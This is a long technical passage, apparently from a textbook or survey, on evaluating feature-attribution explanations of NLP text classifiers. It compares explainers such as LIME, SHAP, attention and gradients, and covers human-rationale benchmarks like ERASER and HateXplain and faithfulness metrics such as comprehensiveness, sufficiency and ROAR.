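Some disagreement comes from biases in the explainers that have little to do with the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases using data with no pattern to explain. They generated random sequences of 20 periods and commas, gave each a random label and trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, to predict the labels. As expected, the models performed at chance level. Across a thousand test sequences, an unbiased explainer should therefore put its top token at each of the 20 positions about equally often.

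They measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.53, LIME 0.23 and Integrated Gradients 0.11. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient scored 0.66, with a strong preference for the start of the sequence, and LIME scored 0.07. Preferences for periods over commas or the reverse were much weaker, at most 0.11. Some of the preference for a position may come from the model, because a network that has learned nothing useful can still react more to its first token. But the explainers were applied to the same trained models, so the differences between them must come from something else.

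The researchers also had the models detect causal statements in three-sentence texts, each shown in all six possible sentence orders. The models got nearly everything right. If position didn't matter, the top token would fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last. For ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, Partition SHAP's explanations were 0.11 away from an even spread, while LIME's were only 0.01 away.

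Kamp and colleagues asked whether the explainer that differs most from the others is also the most biased. For positions in the artificial data, it was, in all six combinations of dataset and model. This suggests distrusting the outlier, but if most explainers are close to an even spread, one that is far from it will necessarily be far from them too. Distrusting the second most different explainer as well can easily be a mistake. On the periods and commas with ModernBERT, LIME had the smallest bias of the six, yet only the plain gradient was further from the other explainers.

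### Agreement as evidence of quality

The problem with the outlier rule applies to any argument that treats agreement as evidence of quality. Explainers can agree because they share a formula. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP have the highest tau in the comparison of LIME, attention and the others on IMDb, and Grad-SHAP is a version of Integrated Gradients with several baselines. Neely and colleagues excluded such pairs from their averages for this reason, which gave a mean of 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.43 for the BiLSTM. Sarpong and Commey point out a relationship that is harder to spot, which is that one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the changes in the input are small. If three of five explainers are related in this way, they can form a majority without adding any independent evidence.

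Methods with similar names can also disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but the tau between them is only 0.11 on IMDb with DistilBERT. Which methods agree can also depend on the measure of similarity. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that trace an output to examples in the training data. These methods form clear families on one measure, but on rank correlation only the family that compares embeddings remains.

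Disagreement isn't good evidence of a fault either. Two explainers can give different and correct answers because they define importance differently, as with the function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Neely and colleagues add that there may be no single ideal ranking, since it is hard to say which word should come first when two words together create a contradiction. In 2022 they advised practitioners to try several explainers and have people check which explanations fit human intuition, possibly along with diagnostic tests, but the human check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

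Disagreement may still be useful as a warning, even if it can't identify the better explainer. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. They had a classifier sort 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories and compared the top 20 tokens from each of five explainers. The classifier found between 74.5% and 85.7% of the abstracts in the four specific categories, such as cancers and heart disease, but only 6% of those in a vague "general" category. The explainers agreed well where the category was clear and much less where it was ambiguous. But this pattern comes from averages for five categories, so it doesn't show whether disagreement on a single abstract would reveal a wrong prediction.

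The warning also fails if the explanations aren't independent. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) proposes 1 − τ as a warning signal for a language model that makes predictions from clinical records, where τ measures how well the language model's ranking of its top features agrees with SHAP's ranking for a separate model based on decision trees. When the language model saw a few solved examples, the top features matched in 1% of cases. When it also saw SHAP's results, the top features matched in 82% of cases, but its predictions were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

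Besides checking the baseline and the treatment of missing words, Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that both explainers explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or tokens, before treating a disagreement as real. They also suggest comparing each explainer with a run that uses more samples, to see how much of the difference is noise. For the nap sentence, SHAP and LIME scored the same seven tokens for the same class, so the next step is to give both the same replacement for missing words and rerun LIME with many more copies. If "nap" drops from the top of LIME's ranking, the settings caused the disagreement, but if it stays there, the user has a reason to test how "nap" affects the classifier's output.

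## Scoring explanations against evidence marked by people

Agreement between explainers does not show which one is better, so researchers also compare their explanations with the words or sentences that people marked as evidence. ERASER, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, calls these marked passages "rationales". To build it, DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets with rationales into one format and paid annotators to mark some of the texts more thoroughly.

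| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Tokens per document | What people marked | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | passages | not measured |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | passages | 0.618 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | phrases | 0.712 |
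| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | sentences | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question is right | 303 | sentences | 0.728 |
| CoS-E | the answer to a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge | 28 | snippets | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | words | 0.743 |

When converting the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues removed FEVER's third class, claims that the sources don't contain enough information to judge. The versions of the Wikipedia articles used for BoolQ had not been kept, so the team searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest paragraph and dropped the question if the match was poor.

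### Enough evidence or all of it

ERASER's rationales should contain enough evidence to determine the label, but many of them leave other evidence out. A negative film review, for example, usually gives several reasons, one of which is enough to classify it, and the original annotators of Movie Reviews did not necessarily mark them all. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two people to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews. They also had crowd workers do this for 199 BoolQ articles and medical professionals for 125 trial reports. The trial reports took 31 minutes each.

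In the validation data for film reviews, the original rationales cover 7.45% of the text and the exhaustive ones cover 19.10%. For clinical trials, the figures are 1.38% and 4.47%. If the two sets of reviews are comparable, the original annotators left out about three fifths of the evidence, and an explainer loses points for including it.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, discusses a text in which "great" occurs more than once and the annotator marks one occurrence. The marked occurrence is a valid reason for the label, but an explainer that picks another one gets no credit.

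Researchers disagree about which datasets contain all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER as more or less complete, while Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expected it to be incomplete. Both groups considered e-SNLI complete. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, because e-SNLI's makers required only one piece of evidence in an explanation of a contradiction or a neutral pair. They advise dataset makers to publish their instructions word for word so that later researchers don't have to guess.

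### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who each mark a random 10% of a text will agree on 82% of its tokens, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

In this example, annotators would have to agree on 93% of the tokens to reach a kappa of 0.61, about the figure for BoolQ.

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in all six datasets as substantial or better, but the figures are not equally reliable. FEVER's 0.854 comes from 24 documents, which members of the team marked and compared with the existing rationales, whereas e-SNLI's 0.743 comes from 9,807 items. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the team compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote, so two independent people would agree less. In Movie Reviews, the annotators marked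 98.9% of the words in the majority's rationale, but only 69.3% of the words they marked were in it. Since each review had two annotators, this suggests that the majority's rationale was mostly the words both had marked, and that about three in ten of the words one person marked were missing from the other's rationale.

Agreement can be much lower on harder material. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had three people mark evidence for or against 104 claims about the climate in 520 snippets from Wikipedia. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. Careful annotators can easily disagree about whether some snippets are evidence. For example, one claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given, and one of its snippets mentions bears but not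 polar bears.

### What the rules let annotators mark

e-SNLI used different rules for marking words under each label. For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise, the sentence to take as true. For contradiction, they also had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis, the sentence to judge. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example with the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The pair is neutral because the premise leaves open what the man is doing. The annotator marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk", but these words alone don't show that the pair is neutral. An explainer that also highlights "shirtless man" in the premise gets a lower score, even if the classifier did compare the two sentences.

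In e-SNLI, annotators marked words only as a step towards writing a sentence that explained the label, and Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that only the sentence justifies a neutral label. They recommend first asking whether highlighting can explain a label at all. It can't when the label depends on something being absent, as when a comment contains no personal attack.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) points out that the e-SNLI annotators also explained labels that other people had already chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that if an annotator doubts the label, the explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

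### Three scores for a match

ERASER has two scores for explanations that select words, and one for explanations that give every word a number. Token F1 counts single tokens. Precision is the share of the explainer's tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of people's tokens that the explainer found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IOU), also called the Jaccard index, measures the overlap between two spans, or unbroken runs of tokens. It is the number of tokens the spans share divided by the number of tokens in one or both spans. ERASER counts a machine's span as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, then calculates an F1 score from the matches.

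Take the invented review "The plot is thin, but the two leads are wonderful together." Suppose an annotator marks "two leads are wonderful together" as evidence that it is positive, and two explainers select five tokens each:

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected spans | "thin", "but", "leads", "wonderful together" | "thin", "leads are wonderful together" |
| Tokens the annotator also marked | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
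| Token F1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Highest IOU of any span | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Explainer B has one match among two spans, so its precision is ½, its recall is 1 and its IOU F1 is 0.67. The explainers differ by only one token: B selects "are" where A selects "but". In B's selection, "are" joins the neighboring tokens into a span long enough to match, while A's selection is split into spans that are too short. The word "are" doesn't make a review positive, so IOU F1 partly rewards explainers for selecting connected text, as people do.

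Token F1 and IOU F1 can also rank real explanations differently. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. They asked crowd workers to classify each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and to give rationales for the hateful and offensive ones. They used ERASER's scores to compare the attention weights of two classifiers with these rationales. BERT had a higher token F1 than an older recurrent network (0.497 against 0.369) but a lower IOU F1 (0.130 against 0.167).

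The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking of the tokens. One calculates precision and recall at every step down the ranking, starting from the highest score, and takes the area under the plot of precision against recall. If all the marked tokens come first, the area is 1. For a long text, a random ranking scores about the share of tokens that people marked, and for a short text it scores somewhat more.

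None of the three scores corrects for chance. If a person marks half of a text and an explainer selects a random half, the token F1 is about 0.5. If each selects a tenth, it is about 0.1. For this reason, Brandl and Eberle use Cohen's kappa, which would be about 0 in both cases. When four language models gave words from short English film reviews as the reasons for their own answers, most of the kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

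### The length of a machine rationale

Computing a token F1 for an explainer such as LIME requires deciding how many tokens count as selected, as top-k agreement does. For tests that remove words, DeYoung and colleagues introduced the rule of taking the highest-scoring tokens up to the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. Mathew and colleagues chose five tokens for every post in HateXplain, because people had highlighted 5.5 on average.

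Fixing the length of explanations limits the score that even a perfect explainer can get. Suppose people marked two words in one post and twelve in another, and the explainer ranks every marked word above the rest. A five-token explanation of the first post includes both marked words but also three wrong ones, for a token F1 of 0.57. In the second post, all five tokens are right but seven are missing, for a token F1 of 0.59. AUPRC doesn't depend on a fixed length and would be 1 for both posts.

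The average rationale length depends on how it is counted. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives an average of nine tokens for HateXplain, perhaps because it merges the annotators' marks or splits words into tokens differently. With nine tokens instead of five, the explainer's score would fall to 0.36 for the first post and rise to 0.86 for the second.

### A ranking that changes with the dataset

DeYoung and colleagues calculated AUPRC for attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores. These are the results for the five datasets on which they used the same design of classifier, BERT with an LSTM on top:

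| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention ranks first on Movie Reviews, followed by gradients and then LIME. The order is reversed on e-SNLI. A researcher who tested only one dataset could recommend attention or LIME, depending on which they chose, with a clear margin either way.

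The random scores are needed to interpret this table. LIME has a much higher AUPRC on CoS-E (0.544) than on Movie Reviews (0.280), but it does worse than random scores on CoS-E. Gradients also do worse than random scores on both CoS-E and FEVER, and attention does worse than random scores on FEVER.

The other two datasets have very long texts, so DeYoung and colleagues had to use a simpler classifier for them. Attention scored 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, and no other method scored above 0.08. Attention's high scores may come from the way software calculates the area under the precision-recall curve. If all tokens have the same score, the curve has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of marked tokens, about 0.014 on Evidence Inference. Common software adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. The area under the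 straight line between the two points is 0.507, very close to attention's 0.506. Removing attention's top words from the trial reports also changed the prediction no more than removing random words, which is further evidence against attention.

DeYoung and colleagues did not favour any single metric or claim to have found the best ones. They released the test rationales, which benchmark makers often keep secret, partly because they thought it was not yet settled which metrics to use.

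### Why a good match can mislead

These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. A human rationale gives reasons for the right answer, so when a classifier gets the answer wrong, as with the nap sentence, a faithful explainer may well agree poorly with the evidence people marked.

A model can also reach the right answer for different reasons than people do. In one of ERASER's baselines, one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions on e-SNLI, one with human rationales and one without. The version trained with rationales classified the sentence pairs with an F1 score of 0.917, and the words it selected matched people's with a token F1 of 0.692. The other version classified the pairs almost as well, with an F1 of 0.903, but its token F1 was only 0.379. It got most answers right using words that often differed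 from the ones people had marked. An explainer that correctly identified those words would score lower against people's markings than one that guessed which words people would mark.

LIME may be in this position on Movie Reviews. Of the three explainers, it agreed least with the evidence people marked, but removing its top words lowered the classifier's confidence the most.

Newer work with generative models shows how a researcher can make explanations match human-marked evidence more closely without improving the explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on texts from ERASER's Movie Reviews and e-SNLI. Each model classified a text and then made a small edit meant to change its own answer. The researchers measured how often the answer changed and what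 share of the edits fell on words that people had marked.

Larger models' edits changed the answer more often (correlation with model size 0.87) and fell on marked words more often (0.78), so models whose edits matched the marked words better usually gave better explanations. But when the prompt told a model to name the key evidence before editing, its edits fell on marked words more often and changed the answer less often, so choosing a prompt by the match alone would have meant picking the worse one.

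### Trying human rationales on models

Carton and colleagues tested whether models can make their predictions from only the words people marked, as should be possible if human rationales were a gold standard for explaining models. They used four kinds of model and six datasets, four of them from ERASER. On five of the six datasets, RoBERTa's confidence fell more than that of logistic regression or a random forest when the models were given only the marked words, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model on the full texts.

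One of their examples pairs the premise that a man "sits" on a couch with the hypothesis that he is "laying down" on it. The annotators marked "sits" and "laying", the words that contradict each other. Removing these words lowered the model's probability for its prediction by 0.999, so the prediction depended on them. But keeping only these words also lowered it, by 0.998. The rationale is good, but the model couldn't use it without the rest of the text.

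Part of the problem is that the models had not been trained on such fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone, its accuracy on them improved in four of the six datasets. Other failures came from the annotators. In one comment with two personal attacks, they had marked only one, and removing it lowered the model's confidence by 0.001. Carton and colleagues concluded that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

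Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that even transformers of similar size respond differently to seeing only the rationale. Across their datasets, BERT generally became less confident in the right label, while ModernBERT generally became more confident. They also trained the models to attend to the marked words. How well the rationales alone preserved a model's confidence did not predict whether this training improved its classifications.

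How well an explanation matches the evidence people mark also depends on the model, even when the explainer stays the same. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) compared human explanations with the words that eight models were sensitive to, according to Integrated Gradients. The base version of BERT had the closest match, larger transformers tended to match less well than smaller ones, and accuracy did not predict the match. Researchers should therefore compare explainers on the same model.

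### When the match is what matters

DeYoung and colleagues say that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use, and for some uses plausibility is the right thing to measure. A doctor who asks whether a treatment worked may want to check the answer in the trial report without reading thousands of words. The original rationales in Evidence Inference cover a little over 1% of the report. A system that highlights the same passage saves the doctor a lot of time, whether or not the model relied on it, because the passage supports the answer. This works only if the doctor reads the passage critically, since a model that gives a wrong answer could also highlight something that seems to support it.

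Human rationales can also help produce explanations that people prefer. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowd workers compared passages selected by the attention of two text classifiers, one trained with human rationales and one without. The workers judged that the passages from the classifier trained with rationales supported its decisions better.

### Later uses of ERASER's scores

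ERASER's plausibility scores have become standard. Palikhe and colleagues present them in their 2025 survey as a way to evaluate explanations of language models, and several scoring libraries include them. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe one such library and use it to compare eight explainers on the Movie Reviews dataset. SHAP best matched the evidence people had marked, with a token F1 of 0.316 and an AUPRC of 0.290. The other seven had similar scores, with token F1 between 0.293 and 0.297 and AUPRC between 0.245 and 0.256.

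Dhaini and colleagues report no score for a random ranking. In ERASER, a random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.259 on Movie Reviews, higher than any of the seven methods scored. The two studies used different models and perhaps different tokens, so this doesn't prove that the seven methods did no better than chance, but their scores are no reason to prefer one method to another.

### Merging several people's marks

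Two or three people marked each hateful or offensive post in HateXplain, and before anyone can calculate a score, someone has to merge their marks. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, show a post about immigration that two annotators called hate speech and one called offensive. Only the latter marked the word "idiot". At least one annotator marked nine of the words, at least two marked six, and all three marked four. Suppose an explainer selects exactly the eight words of the annotator who called the post offensive:

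| Reference | Words in it | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Union: at least one annotator marked the word | 9 | 0.94 |
| Majority: at least two did | 6 | 0.71 |
| Intersection: all three did | 4 | 0.67 |

The average IOU between annotators in HateXplain was 0.35, below the 0.5 that ERASER requires for a match. The evidence that a typical annotator marks might therefore not count as a match for another annotator's.

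Muscato and colleagues also trained BERT on these marks and scored its attention. With one training method, using the union instead of the majority raised IOU F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. A paper that reported only one of these scores could make the change look like a large improvement or a large decline.

The labels in HateXplain are uncertain too, and if a label is doubtful, its rationale is also doubtful as a reference for scoring explanations. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier's predictions differed from the labels of 597 of the 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed those 597 posts and found problems with 335 of the labels. They did not review the other posts, so the share of problematic labels in the whole dataset is unknown.

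### What newer datasets do differently

Some newer datasets keep annotators' disagreements instead of settling them by vote. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses one of these, VariErrNLI, in the version from a 2025 competition, which has about 500 sentence pairs and four annotators. Each annotator chose one or more labels for a sentence pair and wrote a sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. Users can therefore tell an unusual but reasonable view from a mistake. Unlike in e-SNLI, the annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. But their explanations are sentences rather than highlighted words, so token F1 and AUPRC do not apply to them directly.

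Other dataset makers rely on experts. For HateBRXplain (2025), two specialists marked 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for agreement on its rationales, compared with 0.49 for HateXplain. As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Learning to Explain* instead had a language model write the rationales, and two people checked a subset. Their agreement was 0.84 on 195 film-review sentences and 0.64 on 51 sentences from a grammar test. This takes much less human work than asking people to mark every text. But both checkers started from the same machine-written rationale, so some of their agreement may come from both accepting what the model had written. An explainer that scores well against such a reference has matched the evidence another model selected, which two people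 found acceptable in the cases they checked.

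## Scoring explanations by removing words

Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness, rather than its plausibility, by deleting either the words it highlights or all the others and measuring how much the model's confidence changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues put two such tests into ERASER. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

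comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Both formulas measure the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the full text, even if it would predict another class for the shortened one. High comprehensiveness is good, because a model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone should be nearly enough to preserve its confidence. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident in that class on the shortened text. Some papers, such as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), reverse the sign of sufficiency to make higher scores better, so comparing papers requires checking the sign.

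The two scores can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "not bad, great" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.9 to "great" alone, 0.8 to "not bad", 0.2 to "not great" and 0.1 to "bad". Four possible explanations then score as follows:

| Highlighted words | Words left after deletion | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
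|---|---|---|---|
| great | not bad | 0 | 0.1 |
| bad | not great | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| not bad | great | 0.1 | 0 |
| not great | bad | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Of the two single words, "great" correctly scores better on sufficiency and "bad" on comprehensiveness. "Great" is enough for a positive prediction, but so is "not bad", so deleting "great" changes the prediction little. Deleting "bad" changes it a lot, but mainly because the remaining "not great" is a negative judgement rather than the same judgement with less evidence.

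Highlighting "not" as well as "bad" lowers comprehensiveness from 0.7 to 0, although "not bad" is a better reason for a positive prediction than "bad" alone. The comprehensiveness of any selection equals the sufficiency of the remaining words, so an explanation that finds only one of two good reasons in a text will have poor comprehensiveness.

### Averaging over several lengths

As with token F1, the result for an explainer that scores every word depends on how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single number by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averaging the results. They call this the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

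AOPC comprehensiveness = ⅙ × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)]

Here rₖ is the top k percent of the tokens, and k takes the values 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The sum has six terms, but the k = 0 term is always zero, so no explainer can score above 5/6 (about 0.83). AOPC sufficiency uses p(rₖ alone) in the same way.

Suppose the model's confidence falls by 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.48 at the five cuts. These add up to 0.90, so the AOPC is 0.15. More than half of it comes from the last cut, when half the text is missing.

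The cuts also remove different numbers of tokens from long and short texts. From a film review of ERASER's average length, 774 tokens, they remove about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. In a 16-token sentence pair from e-SNLI, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the first two cuts each remove one token or none, depending on how the software rounds.

These are DeYoung and colleagues' AOPC results for Movie Reviews:

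| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the evidence people marked in these reviews, but it has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three explainers. DeYoung and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The sufficiency scores support this less well, since attention scores almost the same as LIME.

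LIME had the best score on both metrics in six of ERASER's seven datasets. However, LIME has an advantage on these metrics because it deletes random words to produce its explanations, which is close to what the metrics do. Explainers that never run the model on shortened texts, such as attention, lack this advantage.

On e-SNLI, attention has a sufficiency of 0.583 and random scores have 0.487, so randomly chosen words preserved the model's confidence better than the words with the most attention.

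Hsia and colleagues also scored explainers on Movie Reviews, using a BERT classifier and highlighting the top 10% of tokens. Comprehensiveness was 0.38 for LIME, 0.26 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for attention. LIME again scored higher than attention, but its score was twice as high as in ERASER. The two papers used different models and removed different shares of the tokens, so their scores are not comparable.

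### Correlations, curves and infidelity

Leave-one-out correlation tests every token's score, including the low ones. It is computed by removing each token separately, recording how much the model's confidence falls, and correlating these falls with the explainer's scores. Jain and Wallace used this test on attention weights.

Calculating the rank correlation for "not bad, great" requires one more invented probability, say 0.5 for "bad, great". Confidence then falls by 0.4 without "not", 0.7 without "bad" and 0.1 without "great". An explainer that ranks "great" first, "not" second and "bad" last has a correlation of −1 with these falls, the worst possible, even though its top word has perfect sufficiency. If occlusion blanks out single tokens in the same way as the test, its correlation is automatically 1 because its scores are exactly these falls.

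DeYoung and colleagues preferred their own metrics partly because they require fewer runs of the model. Scoring a 774-token review takes 775 runs for leave-one-out correlation, but only six for AOPC comprehensiveness.

Deletion and insertion curves use an explanation's whole ranking of features. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them for images, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The deletion curve shows the model's confidence as one removes features from the most to the least important, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve shows the confidence as one starts from a blurred image and restores the features in the same order, and a large area is good. With text, one can start from an empty string.

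For the invented example, suppose the classifier gives the empty text 0.5. The deletion curves for two opposite rankings are:

| Words deleted | Ranking: great, not, bad | Ranking: bad, not, great |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average area under the curve | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After one deletion, the ranking that starts with "bad" looks much better, as it did with comprehensiveness. Over the whole curve, the ranking that starts with "great" is better. It also has the better insertion area, 0.60 against 0.53. The stopping point alone can therefore determine which explanation scores better.

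Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attributions as predictions of how much the output will change. One changes the input by a random amount I, multiplies each attribution φᵢ by the change in its feature, and compares the sum with the actual change in the model's score s:

infidelity = average of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

A lower infidelity is better. In the simplest version for text, each change removes one word. Suppose an explainer gives "not", "bad" and "great" scores of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.05, exactly half the drop in confidence when each word is removed. Its leave-one-out correlation is 1, but its infidelity is 0.055 rather than 0, because infidelity also penalizes scores of the wrong size.

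The conflict between metrics doesn't depend on negation. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features whose score never falls when a feature is added. Its score for the full input is 20, and dividing by 20 turns the scores into probabilities. They compared three explanations, and used the two top features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
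|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric scores a different explanation of the same prediction highest. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics test different claims about the model, so the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for.

### Shortened texts are out-of-distribution inputs

The main objection to removal metrics is that deleting many words from a text, such as every fifth word of a film review, produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. If the model's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the remaining text.

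Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs to be stronger. They say there is no doubt that, for a given trained model, the confidence fell because part of the input was replaced. Training on such altered texts might change how a model reacts, but it would also produce a different model.

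Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Training doesn't teach the model how to react to strange inputs, so its reaction depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word means replacing it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in the training data, so every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The comprehensiveness of "great" is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although the two models treat the word identically.

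The damage done by removing words probably affects some explainers' scores more than others', which makes it a bigger problem for comparing them. Removing scattered words leaves a more broken text than removing a whole phrase, and this extra damage can raise the comprehensiveness of an explainer that highlights scattered words. Hsia and colleagues add that someone can exploit the difference between full and shortened texts to inflate the scores.

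### Attempts to fix the problem and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose a less disruptive replacement for the missing words. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) replaced random portions of the input, from 10% to 80%, with each candidate and measured how much the model's performance dropped. They chose the candidate with the smallest drop, reasoning that all the candidates remove information and any additional drop is more likely to come from the strangeness of the altered input. For text, this was the mask token in the model they show. The reasoning is plausible but not certain, since a replacement could also cause a smaller drop by leaving some information in place. For example, a row of mask tokens still shows how many words are missing and where.

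Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It removes the features that an explainer ranks highest from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on shortened inputs, they are not unusual for it, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information. Comparing four explainers at five levels of removal takes 20 training runs, before any repeats with different random seeds.

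The larger problem, as Hsia and colleagues point out, is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. If ROAR removes "great" from every review, the new model can learn to rely on "not bad", and its accuracy may hardly change even if the original model always relied on "great". A recursive form of ROAR for text addresses such substitutes by removing a few words, retraining, and computing new explanations from the retrained model before removing more. This finds redundant evidence more reliably, but it takes the test even further from the original model. Both forms also give one result for a whole dataset, so neither can show whether the explanation of a particular prediction is faithful.

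Hase and colleagues propose training the model on shortened texts from the start. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. If the remaining words give no information about the label, the model can do no better than learn how common each label is, which is a sensible prediction for a text without evidence. They can then test individual explanations on the same model that makes the predictions. This training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets.

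Training with random deletions works for people who train their own models, but not for someone who has to explain an existing model. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that it removes all influence of the random starting weights. Because the deletions are random, the model rarely sees a text in training that is missing exactly its most important words, which is the kind of text it gets when someone measures comprehensiveness.

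They also tried searching directly for the words that give the best score. Their search method was the only one, among methods including LIME and Integrated Gradients, that consistently beat trying random selections when all were given the same amount of computation. It improved on the next best method by up to 5.4 points in sufficiency and 17 points in comprehensiveness. Anyone who accepts one of these metrics as the definition of a good explanation could therefore drop the usual explainers and search for the highest score.

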